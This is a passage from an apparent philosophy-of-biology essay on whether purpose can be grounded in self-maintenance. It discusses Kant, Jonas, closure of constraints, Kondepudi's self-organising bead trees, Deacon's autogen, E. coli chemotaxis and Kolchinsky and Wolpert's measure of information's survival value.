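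Babcock and McShea's account of agency also depends on where control lies. They imagine one swimmer dragged away from the shore by a strong current and another who swims out to escape noisy children. They count both movements as goal-directed, but only the second swimmer acts as an agent, because the desire for quiet is inside the swimmer and controls the movement. By "control" they mean that changes in one thing reliably produce changes in another. Someone who throws dice may determine how the dice land without controlling the result. They hope this account will satisfy some critics, including Terrence Deacon and Miguel García-Valdecasas, because it locates agency inside the organism even though each directing field is larger than the part it directs.

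The account implies that a hurricane has a little agency, because its rotation shapes the eye at its centre. It also implies that a bacterium has more agency when no food gradient steers it, even though it will eventually starve, and that a beetle has more when an experimenter covers its eyes. Babcock and McShea accept these surprising results and argue that organisms do best when they give up some agency to their surroundings.

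But if agency is the capacity to act for ends that are in some sense one's own, it is hard to see how hiding the sky gives the beetle more of it. The beetle still pushes its ball, but it wanders and is less able to get away from the pile. It depends less on its surroundings, but it has no new end and no better way to reach the one it had.

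## Self-maintenance as the mark of purpose

On a view that goes back to Kant, purpose begins when a system's activity produces the conditions of its own existence, and this is why some ends belong to the system that pursues them. A beetle dies if it stops feeding, but a ball rolling in a bowl exists whether or not it reaches the bottom.

### From Kant to Jonas

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant called an organism a natural purpose, a thing that is both cause and effect of itself. His example was a tree. It produces other trees of its kind, it grows by turning what it absorbs into its own substance, and its parts sustain one another, since the leaves feed the branches that bear them. One wheel in a watch moves another but does not produce it, and the watch cannot replace a lost wheel.

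Kant thought people could not understand an organism through mechanical causes alone. He held that they have to judge it as if an idea of the whole had guided its formation, though this does not entitle them to say that anyone designed it. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, credit him with separating organisms from artefacts, whose purpose comes from outside, and from physical systems, which have none. They add that he had great difficulty fitting organisms into his picture of natural science. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes how their approach departs from his by giving self-organisation priority over design.

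The philosopher Hans Jonas based purpose on metabolism in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, which remains the same stone by keeping the same matter, an organism keeps its form while its matter changes, so it must go on taking in new matter or die. Jonas thought cybernetics had missed this need, since a machine still exists when switched off but an animal must stay active to exist. He also attributed a kind of inwardness to all living things, which is more than primitive purpose requires.

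### Work that builds its own channels

Mossio, Bich and Alvaro Moreno have developed a modern version of the view, called the organisational account, that does not appeal to inwardness. It draws on an idea from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who started from the chemist Peter Atkins's description of work as a constrained release of energy.

A gas in a cylinder shows what the constraint contributes. If the gas slowly pushes out a piston while its temperature stays constant, the work it does is

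w = nRT ln(V₂/V₁)

where n is the amount of gas in moles, R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature, and V₁ and V₂ are the volumes before and after. One mole at 300 kelvin does about 1,730 joules of work as it doubles in volume. If the same gas rushes into an empty container instead, it can reach the same volume and temperature without doing any work. The difference comes from the cylinder and piston, which channel the expansion.

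Making an engine's cylinder also takes work, which somebody else has done beforehand. Kauffman pointed out that a cell does such work for itself, using energy from food to build the enzymes and membranes that let it extract energy from more food. In his work–constraint cycle, constraints channel energy into work, and the work builds constraints. Mossio and Bich think this cycle is necessary for life but too general to describe it, because it doesn't specify how the constraints depend on one another.

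### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, fill this gap with a series of definitions. Suppose a process turns A into B. Something is a constraint on that process, over a given length of time, if it meets two conditions:

1. It makes a difference to how the process produces B.
2. The process leaves unchanged those of its features that make the difference.

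An enzyme speeds up a reaction and is intact when the reaction ends. Blood vessels direct oxygen to the neighbourhood of every cell and keep their shape while the oxygen passes. Both are constraints over these periods, but food is not, because the body uses it up. Over longer periods, enzymes decay and blood vessels change, so something has to repair or replace them. One constraint depends on another if the second acts on a process that produces the features the first needs for its role.

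A set of constraints has closure if it meets three further conditions:

1. Each constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other in the set.
2. At least one other constraint in the set depends on it.
3. The set cannot be divided into two sets that each have closure.

"Directly" means that no other process comes between one constraint's action and the feature it helps produce in the other. Without the third condition, two unrelated cells would count as a single system.

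A much simplified cell has three constraints. Its ribosomes (the structures that build proteins) make an enzyme, the enzyme makes material for the membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of new ribosomes together while they assemble.

| Constraint | Depends on | Contributes to |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | Ribosomes | Membrane |
| Membrane | Enzyme | Ribosomes |
| Ribosomes | Membrane | Enzyme |

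The dish that holds the cell also constrains it, but the cell does not produce the dish, so the dish is outside the set. A pigment is also outside the set if the ribosomes make it but nothing else depends on it. The cell still needs food from its surroundings, so closure does not make it self-sufficient.

Closure is also the basis for a definition of function in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009), which covers systems that maintain themselves through differentiated parts. In the simplified cell, the enzyme's function is to make membrane material, while the pigment has no function.

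### The argument and its norm

We can state the organisational argument for purpose in four steps:

1. If a system's activity helps determine the conditions of its own existence, then maintaining those conditions is the system's own goal.
2. A system's activity does this if, and only if, the system produces some of the constraints on which that activity depends.
3. Organisms produce such constraints, because their constraints have closure.
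4. Therefore organisms have a goal of their own, which is to maintain the conditions of their existence.

The "only if" in the second premise excludes circular processes such as the water cycle. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes and seas, and evaporation produces clouds again. But the water cycle does not produce the slope of the ground, which channels the rivers. Rivers do dig their own beds, but Mossio and Bich reply that the cycle would continue even if rivers did not. The philosopher Georg Toepfer disagrees and counts such cycles as teleological.

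The organisational account bases purpose on how an organism works now. On the rival view, based on natural selection, a trait has a purpose because its past effects helped ancestors survive and reproduce. A cell that formed by chance this morning could already have purposes on the organisational account, but not on the selection account. Mossio and Bich think that selection requires organisms that already maintain themselves, since otherwise nothing could survive to reproduce.

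They derive a norm, or standard of success and failure, from the same circle. An organism has to behave in certain ways to keep existing, so its conditions of existence are the standard for what it does. Starvation is therefore bad for a bacterium whatever anyone else wants, while a cold room doesn't harm a thermostat.

However, the fact that an organism has to maintain itself to survive may not show that death is bad for it. An engine has to have fuel or it will stop, but this causal fact does not make stopping bad for the engine. We need the further premise that the organism's existence is good for it. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that organisational accounts fail to specify norms of the right kind.

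Broken parts raise a related difficulty. A heart that has stopped pumping no longer helps to maintain the body. If only constraints in the closed set have functions, the heart seems to have lost its function, so it cannot be failing to perform it. A defender can reply that the rest of the body still needs its blood pumped, and that hearts normally do this. But what hearts normally do depends on the past or on other hearts, and the account was meant to rely only on the present organisation of one organism.

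### Flames and hurricanes

A candle flame also seems to produce the conditions of its own existence. As the theorist Mark Bickhard points out, its heat keeps the temperature high enough for burning and turns wax into the vapour it burns. The hot gas rises, carrying away the products of combustion and drawing in fresh oxygen. A hurricane sustains itself in a similar way. Water vapour from a warm sea condenses in rising air and releases heat, so the air rises faster and draws in wind at the surface. The wind evaporates more water, which supplies more heat.

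Most people would deny that either has a purpose. On the organisational account, this depends on whether such a structure helps create the conditions it needs or outside conditions are enough to determine its behaviour. Mossio and Bich report disagreement about this. On one reading, a flame's overall pattern channels the gas flow that maintains the pattern. On another, the pattern is only our description of what the gas does and has no effect of its own.

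They accept that if the first reading is correct, a flame has a minimal purpose. It would still lack closure, because its only constraint would be the overall pattern. Its parts would therefore have no functions. This reply distinguishes the flame from the cell, but it does not show that the flame lacks a purpose, because the second premise requires a system to produce some of its constraints and does not require closure.

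Whether requiring closure would exclude the flame depends on how closure is defined. One might divide the flame into two constraints that maintain each other, a hot zone and a current of air. But there is a principled reason to reject the hot zone as a constraint. Montévil and Mossio do not count something as a constraint if it gives up energy to the process it acts on, even when another process replaces that energy, and the hot zone gives up heat to the wax.

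The cup of wax in a burning candle is harder to reject as a case of self-maintenance. In lectures published in 1861, the physicist Michael Faraday explained that the air rising around a candle cools its outer edge. The edge stays solid while the wax near the wick melts, forming a cup that holds the liquid fuel. The cup keeps its shape as wax flows to the wick, and the air current keeps its pattern as air passes through it. The current maintains the cup, which in turn helps maintain the current by keeping the flame supplied with fuel.

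The word "directly" excludes the candle. The wax must climb the wick, evaporate and burn before it affects the air, so the current depends on the cup only indirectly. Montévil and Mossio link direct dependence to the close integration of living things, but say they do not offer a theoretical justification for giving it so much importance. Until someone provides one, the exclusion is partly arbitrary, even though it is precise.

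Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, now considers closure too narrow a basis for purpose, because it concerns only the production and replacement of parts. He proposes to base purpose on regulatory control, an organism's ability to adjust its internal processes and behaviour in ways that maintain it. A flame burns faster or slower as conditions change, but it has no separate means of switching to another activity when its wax runs low. This lack of regulatory control is a better reason to exclude the flame than the number of its constraints, though requiring such control makes purpose more demanding than self-maintenance alone.

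### Metal beads that move toward more current

A laboratory experiment has produced a structure that depends on a flow of energy and moves to where the flow is greater. In *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system*, Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015) placed 10 to 60 chromium beads, each 4 millimetres across, in a 15-centimetre dish of viscous oil. They hung an electrode about 4 centimetres above the oil, put a metal ring in the dish as the other electrode, and applied 15,000 to 30,000 volts.

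The voltage makes the beads attract one another and stirs the oil. The beads form strings, and eventually one string touches the ring and becomes a "tree" with swaying branches. The current through the system then rises sharply. If the experimenters turn off the voltage, the tree falls apart.

The researchers described the behaviour by the rate at which the system produces entropy:

Σ = VI/T

where V is the voltage, I is the current and T is the absolute temperature. At 26,000 volts, 50 millionths of an ampere and 293 kelvin, this is about 4.4 millijoules per kelvin each second. Because the voltage was fixed and the temperature hardly changed, a higher Σ simply meant a higher current.

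They then tested whether the tree's movements were directed:

- **Gates.** With the upper electrode off centre, they used two plastic gates to confine the base of a tree to a part of the ring where the current was lower. The tree moved back and forth between the gates. When they opened one, it moved to where the current was higher.
- **Tilting.** They tipped the dish by 5 degrees for 5 seconds, which shifted a tree from its preferred place. Once the dish was level, the tree went back.
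- **Coating.** They covered part of the ring with a material of high electrical resistance. A tree moved as far as the edge of the coating and then backed away.
- **Damage.** When they broke off a branch, the beads reattached, sometimes in a different arrangement, and the current recovered.

They also arranged 20 beads by hand into trees of different lengths. A single tree of 20 beads carried the most current. When they disturbed sets of short trees by tilting the dish, the beads tended to regroup into longer ones.

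These results show persistence and plasticity in a structure that exists only while current flows through it. In this respect the tree is closer to an organism than the ball is. *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution* (Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon, 2020) calls the tree's movements "foraging" and describes the system as a "missing link" between organisms and dissipative structures such as flames.

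However, the tree does not produce its beads, its oil or its voltage. It channels the current that holds it together, so it has at most the single constraint that Mossio and Bich grant a flame. The tree between the gates also did not need to move to survive, since it stayed intact where the current was lower. The experiment shows that the tree tends toward more current, not that it tends to do whatever keeps it in existence. Electrical forces draw the tree toward places where charge has collected on the oil, much as gravity draws the ball downhill.

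According to the 2015 paper, no existing theory explains why the current rises. The effect is not a general law either, because an ordinary resistor at constant voltage heats up and then carries less current. The experiments also do not show that the beads find the arrangement with the highest possible current, although the 2020 paper says that they maximise it. In the journal's published *Review Reports*, an anonymous referee objected to this claim and suggested building trees with even lower resistance, perhaps with trunks two beads wide, to see whether they last when the voltage comes on. The referee also pointed to other non-living systems already known to behave in lifelike ways. Another referee recommended rejecting the paper, partly because the same equations can describe organisms and industrial equipment, which made the paper's sharp contrast between organisms and machines look artificial.

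### Deacon's autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon thinks that flames and similar structures lack something essential to purpose. A flame uses up the wax it depends on, and nothing in it preserves the ability to burn again. In *Incomplete Nature* (2012), he describes a hypothetical molecular system, the autogen, that would preserve this kind of ability. It combines two processes, neither of which has a purpose by itself:

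1. Two kinds of molecule each speed up the production of the other from raw materials nearby. By itself, this reaction would go on until the raw materials ran out or the molecules drifted apart.
2. The reaction also produces a by-product whose molecules fit together into a closed shell, as the proteins of many viruses do. By itself, shell-building would stop when there were no more loose pieces.
3. Shells form most readily where their pieces are most concentrated, which is close to the reaction. A shell is therefore likely to enclose some of the molecules that drive it.
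4. Inside the closed shell, the reaction soon stops for lack of raw materials, but its molecules stay together.
5. If heat or a collision breaks the shell where there are fresh raw materials, the reaction starts again and makes new pieces, and a shell closes once more. If two shells form, the autogen has reproduced.

The reaction and the assembly of the shell each prevent the other from ending in the usual way. The reaction supplies the pieces of the shell, and the shell stops the reacting molecules from dispersing. According to Deacon, this relation between the two processes is what lasts, since any particular molecule may be lost and replaced. He calls systems with this kind of mutual dependence teleodynamic.

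The autogen is meant to show how a system could have a purpose of its own before there were genes, cells or nervous systems. Unlike the organisms Jonas described, a closed autogen persists without doing anything, much as a dry seed can survive for years with almost no activity. A theory that living things must keep acting or cease to exist has to allow for such pauses, perhaps by treating the ability to resume activity as part of what the system maintains.

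Critics can still ask why repair should count as the autogen's goal. Chemistry explains each step, and the broken shell re-forms only if the right materials happen to be nearby. The ball in the bowl also returns to its end state after a disturbance. Deacon answers that the autogen rebuilds the conditions that make its repair possible, whereas the ball does nothing to make or mend the bowl. That is a real difference, but we can treat it as the beginning of purpose only if we accept the first premise of the organisational argument.

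### From existence to a goal

That premise is the most disputed. A system's existence may depend on an activity without being the goal of that activity. In early spring, for example, a patch of snow may last only because its white surface reflects most of the sunlight that would otherwise melt it, but few people would say that the snow reflects light in order to last. Anyone who accepts the premise must either say that the snow has a goal or explain why it does not help determine its own conditions of existence.

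The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that organisms continually produce themselves, a process they called autopoiesis, but in the early 1970s they denied that such systems have goals. Varela later changed his mind, and in 2002 he and Andreas Weber defended natural purpose. Mossio and Bich think that rejecting purpose obscures how organisms differ from everything else. But we can describe that difference by saying that organisms maintain themselves, without adding that they do so for an end. García-Valdecasas argues that autocatalysis, a chemical process in which a reaction's products speed up the reaction, has the defining features of autopoiesis without being teleological.

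A supporter of the account can answer that a thing's purpose explains why it is there, and that self-maintenance provides such an explanation. A heart exists today partly because its earlier beats kept the body alive. This explanation is sound and does not require the future to affect the past. But because it relies on what earlier beats did, it does not show that the present beat is directed toward tomorrow's survival.

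Organisms also do many things that do not help them survive. Some salmon die after spawning, and a worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. To account for reproduction, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno argued in 2011 that the self-maintaining system can extend across generations. A defender of the account could similarly treat the bee's whole colony as the system. Mossio and Bich have no objection in principle to attributing closure, and therefore purpose, to partnerships between species and to whole ecosystems. But the account would then explain the sting by a goal of the colony rather than the bee's own.

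Bich's regulatory control covers a wider range of behaviour than closure, but its goal is still the organism's own maintenance, so it has the same difficulty with a prisoner on hunger strike, who closely controls his behaviour for an end that may kill him. A defender can say that self-maintenance was only the earliest purpose and that others developed from it. The account would then be compatible with the hunger strike but would not explain its purpose.

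## Survival-directed behaviour in bacteria

A bacterium cannot choose to starve, as a person can, so it is a simpler case for asking whether behaviour can aim at survival. *Escherichia coli* lives in the human gut and swims toward dissolved sugars and amino acids. Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis, and they understand its mechanism well enough to ask whether the cell is heading for food or just for a chemical signal that usually comes with food.

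### Runs and tumbles

The cell is about a thousandth of a millimetre across and swims with about six thin helical filaments, each turned by its own rotary motor. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a "run". When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell "tumbles" without getting far, then sets off again in a more or less random direction. Runs last about one second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second, and the cell swims at about 20 micrometres per second (Berg, 1988, *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*). A track from 1972, which Lecuit reproduces in *Cellular Motility*, shows 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, the longest lasting 3.57 seconds.

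In a uniform solution the cell wanders. When there is more attractant on one side, runs in that direction last longer, while runs the other way keep their usual length, so Berg called *E. coli* an "optimist". Each cell's own movement is biased, unlike that of a diffusing sugar molecule. In Berg's simulation of 100 cells for ten minutes each, the cells drifted toward the attractant at an average of 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8 per cent of their swimming speed.

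### Comparing the present with the recent past

To lengthen the right runs, the cell has to detect whether the concentration is rising. It could not do this well by comparing the concentrations at its front and rear. In *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Macnab and Koshland (1972) considered a gradient that falls off over 20 millimetres. Across a bacterium 2 micrometres long, the concentration in such a gradient differs by only one part in 10,000. At a low concentration, a small volume of water at one end might contain 60 molecules of the attractant. By Schrödinger's square-root rule, that number varies by about 8, or 13 per cent, which is more than a thousand times the difference the cell would have to detect.

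They therefore tested whether bacteria compare concentrations over time. They quickly mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, from one uniform concentration of attractant into another, so that there was no gradient in space. The cells tumbled after a sudden decrease in concentration and swam unusually smoothly after a sudden increase. Both effects wore off, as we would expect if the cells respond to changes in concentration.

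Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back the comparison goes. They fixed each cell to a surface by one filament, so that the motor spun the whole cell, and gave it a brief pulse of attractant. For about a second the cell spun counterclockwise more often than usual, and for the next three seconds less often. The two effects were equal in size. We can simplify the resulting rule to

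signal = average concentration over the last second − average over the three seconds before

If the concentration in four successive seconds is 10, 11, 12 and 13, the signal is 13 − 11 = 2, and the run is likely to last longer. If the concentration stays at 13, the signal is zero.

A comparison over a few seconds suits the cell. Over a much shorter time, chance variation in the number of molecules would swamp the signal. Collisions with water molecules can turn the cell by 90 degrees within ten seconds, so a much longer comparison would be out of date.

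### From receptor to motor

The cell makes this comparison with a handful of proteins:

1. Attractant binds to receptors in the cell's membrane.
2. The binding makes CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors, less active. When CheA is active, it passes phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY.
3. CheY carrying phosphate diffuses to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate.
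4. When more attractant binds, less CheY carries phosphate, so the motors turn counterclockwise for longer and the run continues.
5. Meanwhile the enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which brings CheA back toward its usual activity. When attractant becomes scarcer, the enzyme CheB removes methyl groups.

The motors respond within 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, according to *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli*. Methylation is slower, so the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, which the cell can compare with the present concentration. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* also describes mutants that lack CheR and CheB. They responded to the concentration over the last second much as normal cells do, but made no short-term comparisons, and after a small increase in attractant they failed to adapt for as long as 12 seconds.

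The system is very sensitive. A cell has about 600 receptors for the amino acid aspartate, and Berg reports that if attractant binds to one more of them, the share of time the motor turns counterclockwise briefly rises by about a tenth.

### How much information the cell acquires

One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether the cell is swimming up or down a gradient. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how strongly CheA responds to changes in concentration and how much its activity fluctuates anyway. From this they calculated the rate at which a typical cell acquires information in a shallow gradient:

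I = 0.22 g²

where I is in bits per second and g is the steepness of the gradient, roughly the fractional increase in concentration per millimetre. If the concentration increases by about 20 per cent per millimetre, I is about 0.009 bits per second, or one bit every two minutes. Telling up from down before each tumble would take about one bit per second, so the cell's choice of when to tumble is only slightly better than chance.

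Even so, cells in such a gradient climb at about 0.9 micrometres per second, or 3 millimetres an hour. Mattingly and colleagues calculated the fastest climb possible at a given information rate. This limit rises with the square root of the rate, so quadrupling the information rate doubles the maximum speed. The cells reached about 66 per cent of the limit.

Bacteria could in principle learn much more about a gradient than they do. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, calculated how much information a cell could get from the random arrival of molecules at its surface. In very shallow gradients the cells captured at most about 1.4 per cent of it, and in the steepest gradient considered, about 10 per cent, mainly because of random fluctuations in their own signalling. Berg and the physicist Edward Purcell had conjectured that bacteria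 come close to the physical limit. In McShea and Babcock's terms, the gradient is the field that directs the cell, but these measurements show that the cell's machinery determines how much the field affects it.

### Reasons to say that the cell has a goal

The bacterium passes the behavioural tests of plasticity and persistence. It can approach the attractant from any side, and it resumes its drift even though tumbles and collisions with water molecules constantly turn it off course. Unlike the ball in the bowl, it has a sensor and a separate supply of energy. Protons flowing into the cell drive the motors, and the attractant only affects which way they turn.

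Mutations can stop bacteria from swimming toward food without impairing their ability to swim. In 1967 John Armstrong, Julius Adler and Margaret Dahl isolated 40 mutants that had normal flagellar filaments and swam well but did not move toward attractants. One mutant they studied closely still consumed the amino acid serine but no longer swam toward it. The tendency to approach food therefore depends on particular parts of the cell, not just on the ability to swim and feed.

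Chemotaxis also benefits the bacterium itself. Mattingly and colleagues note that it gives bacteria an advantage even over undirected swimming when chemicals are unevenly distributed. A bacterium that finds sugar can use it to repair itself and divide. On the organisational account, this makes self-maintenance the cell's own goal.

### Attractants the cell cannot use

Many biologists once thought that bacteria sense the energy they get from food. Adler tested this idea in 1969. He put a thin tube containing a chemical into a suspension of *E. coli*, waited an hour, and counted the bacteria inside. At the glucose concentration that attracted the most bacteria, he counted about 187,000 more than the few thousand that enter a tube without any attractant.

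Adler then tried galactose on mutants that lacked three enzymes needed to use it, and they still gathered strongly in the tube. Normal cells did not approach glycerol, although they can live on it. Serine attracted them strongly, but pyruvate, which they make from serine and readily consume, did not attract them. He concluded that the cells detect the attractants themselves, whether or not they benefit from them.

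In the 2021 measurements of climbing speed, *E. coli* also climbed efficiently toward α-methyl-aspartate, an attractant it can hardly use as food. It therefore seems more accurate to say that the cell heads for places where its receptors bind more attractant than to say that it heads for food. Only the first description predicts what Adler's mutants did.

Some chemotaxis, however, does depend on what a chemical does for the cell. According to *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a growing body of research shows that in at least some species a cell's metabolism continually affects where it swims, and some evidence suggests the same in *E. coli*. *Chemotaxis Towards Aromatic Compounds* describes receptors in other bacteria that respond to FAD, a molecule involved in metabolism, while the cell is breaking down a chemical. A cell that relied only on such receptors would stop swimming towards galactose if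 it lost the ability to use it. It would still depend on a signal, and a poison that affected FAD in the same way could attract it, but the signal is much more closely tied to whether a chemical benefits the cell.

Someone who holds that bacteria pursue a goal can also reply that relying on fallible cues is a normal part of pursuing one. A hungry man who bites into a wax apple because of its colour and shape was still looking for food. The cues that bacteria use are often good ones. *Metabolic Value Chemoattractants Are Preferentially Recognized at Broad Ligand Range Chemoreceptor* reports on a receptor in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* that binds both chemicals the bacterium can use and chemicals it can't. In a group of 15 similar chemicals, the only usable one occupies half of these receptors at a concentration of 7 micromolar, while the others need an average of 63 micromolar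 to do the same. *E. coli* also avoids some harmful conditions. *Deciphering Bacterial Chemorepulsion* notes that it swims towards protocatechuic acid at low concentrations but away from it at high ones, which slow its growth.

The reply shows that Adler's results are compatible with a goal, but not that the goal is food. We know what the man wanted because he spat out the wax. Adler's mutants had no comparable reaction and were still in the tube at the end of the hour. The receptor and motor pathway responds to galactose in the same way whether or not it feeds the cell. If finding food is the goal, the reason must lie outside this pathway, perhaps in the cell's ancestry or in what happens to the cell when the pathway fails.

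### What natural selection adds

According to selected-effect theories, which rival the organisational account, a trait is for whatever effect caused natural selection to favour it in the organism's ancestors. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) illustrate this with a frog that snaps its tongue at small black spots. Among the frog's ancestors, such spots were usually flies, and frogs that ate flies left more offspring. The sight of a spot therefore means "fly", even when the spot is something else.

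The same reasoning applies to *E. coli*. Among its ancestors, cells that swam longer when attractant increased found more food and left more descendants. The mechanism is therefore for finding food, even in a mutant that cannot use what it finds. On this view the mutant's behaviour is a failure, and we could not learn this from a description of its receptors and motors alone.

It is less clear whether ancestry can single out food as what the mechanism is for. Where the ancestors lived, moving toward attractant usually meant moving toward food, so selection favoured both. A supporter can answer that only the food explains why those cells left more descendants, since attractant without nourishment would not have helped them. That seems right, but by the same reasoning the food mattered only because it led to offspring, so we could say that the mechanism is for reproduction. The theory needs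 a way to decide which step in this chain is the mechanism's purpose.

A trait such as a stag's antlers can have a selected effect without having a goal. In *E. coli*, the selected mechanism happens to correct the cell's course. Selection explains why cells with this mechanism exist, but the mechanism itself makes each correction. A run lasts longer because less CheY carries phosphate at that moment.

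Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to selected-effect theories because such theories depend on a system's past. It is unclear how to apply them to non-living systems, the earliest cells or organisms designed in a laboratory. Someone who thinks that purpose comes only from selection could accept this limit and say that the first cells had no purpose. But a bacterium that formed by chance would feed, repair itself and starve like any other, so it is hard to see why ancestry alone should decide whether its behaviour has a purpose.

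### Droplets that solve mazes

Movement along a chemical gradient does not require life. Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010), in *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, placed droplets of oil or solvent at the entrance of a small maze. The droplets were about a millimetre wide and contained a weak acid. A lump of gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at the exit made the liquid in the maze more acidic toward that end. *Oil droplets can navigate complex maze* (2010) explains that the difference in acidity set up currents in the droplets, which carried them along the gradient. The droplets reached the exit in about a minute by the shortest path. Neatorama's *Humans and rats can traverse a maze and so can a drop of oil* (2010) adds that one droplet went off course twice and corrected itself.

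The droplet can follow the acid gradient through the maze without working out the route. Acid spreading from the exit reaches the entrance soonest along the shortest path, so following the increase in acidity leads back that way. *Maze-solving by chemotaxis* (Reynolds, 2010) found in simulations that anything that follows a gradient will take the shortest route to its source, whatever the shape of the maze. It compared this result with parasitic worms that reach plant roots by the shortest path through the pores in soil. Solving a maze is therefore poor evidence of anything like thought in worms or droplets.

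The droplets show persistence and plasticity, so they too are goal-directed on a purely behavioural definition. But the acidity acts directly on the droplet's surface, as the slope of the bowl acts on the ball. Unlike the bacterium, the droplet has no receptors that control a separate motor, and it keeps no record of earlier concentrations.

Bacteria and droplets also differ in what they gain from their movement. Reaching the acid does not help a droplet last or replace the chemicals that drive it. This difference can disappear on a single occasion, since one of Adler's mutants gains nothing from reaching galactose either. But in a gradient of serine, the same pathway will lead the mutant to food, while no gradient leads the droplet to anything it needs.

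### Measuring what information is worth to survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose a way to measure this difference without referring to ancestry. They start with the correlations between a system and its surroundings, such as the match between the direction a bacterium swims and the position of its food. They then imagine scrambling these correlations while leaving everything else unchanged, and define the value of the information to the system as the resulting drop in its chance of survival.

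One of their examples is a bird that has hidden food for the winter. If we moved many such birds into one another's forests, their memories would no longer match the hiding places and more of them would starve, so the information in those memories has a high value. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would last as long as before. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would be about as strong an hour later as if it had not been moved. The measure therefore distinguishes the bird from the hurricane, although both depend on a flow of energy.

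Invented numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose food lies to the left or the right of a cell with equal probability. A cell that reaches the food has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and a cell that goes the wrong way has a 10 per cent chance. A normal cell always goes the right way, so its chance is 0.9. After scrambling, it goes the right way only half the time, and its chance is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

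The value of the information is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A mutant that always swims away from food has a 0.1 chance of survival. Scrambling would raise this to 0.5, so the information has a value of −0.4, and the mutant would do better if it sensed nothing.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert usually measure survival by entropy instead. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a system with high entropy is unlikely to be alive. If p is the chance of survival, the entropy of the two outcomes in bits is

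H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This formula treats the two outcomes alike, so a 90 per cent chance of survival gives the same entropy as a 90 per cent chance of death. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore add the entropy within each outcome, which is far greater for a dead cell because its atoms can be arranged in many more ways. In the table, death adds 20 bits, which is also an invented figure; the real one would be enormously larger.

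| Case | Chance of survival | Entropy of the two outcomes | Entropy with 20 bits added for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cell | 0.9 | 0.47 | 2.47 |
| Either cell after scrambling | 0.5 | 1.00 | 11.00 |
| Mutant that avoids food | 0.1 | 0.47 | 18.47 |

In the third column, the mutant appears to do as well as the normal cell. In the last column, scrambling the information raises the normal cell's entropy by about 8.5 bits and lowers the mutant's by about 7.5, so the information helps the normal cell and harms the mutant, as expected.

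The method also measures how much of a system's information matters. Suppose the cell has one bit about the position of the food and 1,000 bits about features irrelevant to its survival. Scrambling the 1,000 bits does not affect its chance of surviving, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert count only the remaining bit as meaningful. A real bacterium keeps acquiring information as it swims, so in this case they scramble the continuing flow of information from the surroundings as well as the correlations present at the start.

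By this measure, one of Adler's mutants gets no value from sensing galactose when only galactose is present, but a great deal from the same machinery when serine is nearby. This seems a fair description of the mutant's situation, but it means that the value depends on the cell's surroundings and the period considered. A normal bacterium in a well-stirred broth would score zero, even with all its abilities intact.

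Whoever applies the measure also has to decide what counts as survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this and hope that researchers may one day derive the standard from a system's own dynamics. They point out that almost any goal requires the system to keep existing, so survival is a less arbitrary choice than most. But the measure can give a high value even where the purpose is clearly someone else's. In a cold winter, a thermostat keeps the pipes of an empty house from freezing. If we scrambled the match between its switching and the indoor temperature, the pipes might burst and ruin the house. The information therefore helps the house survive, although the house is kept warm for its owners.

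## What Schrödinger's distinction adds to the question of purpose

Schrödinger explained the even spread of sugar as the average result of random events, and the growth of a hen's egg into a chicken as the result of a structure that was already ordered. Neither explanation involves a goal, but each affects what we can conclude when something reliably reaches the same end state.

### When convergence is evidence of a goal

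Sugar molecules in water spread out evenly, as do the balls in the Ehrenfests' urns, although nothing in either system specifies that result in advance. Convergence on an end state is therefore weak evidence of purpose by itself.

Settling into a regular end state is weaker evidence of a goal the more often things without goals settle too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unfamiliar object has a 10 per cent chance of having a goal, and that 90 per cent of things with goals settle. If only 5 per cent of things without goals settle, seeing the object do so raises the chance that it has a goal to 67 per cent. If 60 per cent of them settle, the chance rises only to 14 per cent. The higher figure for things without goals is probably closer to the truth, because hot things cool, dissolved things spread and moving things slow down.

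This argument removes one reason for thinking that sugar has a purpose, but it does not prove that sugar has none. Someone who attributes purpose to all of nature on other grounds can accept the whole argument.

Schrödinger's square-root rule also helps us recognise when averaging is not the explanation. Averaging needs large numbers, so if a system with only a few relevant parts reaches the same end every time, some structure must be causing this, as Schrödinger argued for the gene. But the same reasoning applies to a single ball in a bowl, where the bowl is the structure, so finding a structure does not settle whether the system has a goal.

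### From the code-script to the genetic programme

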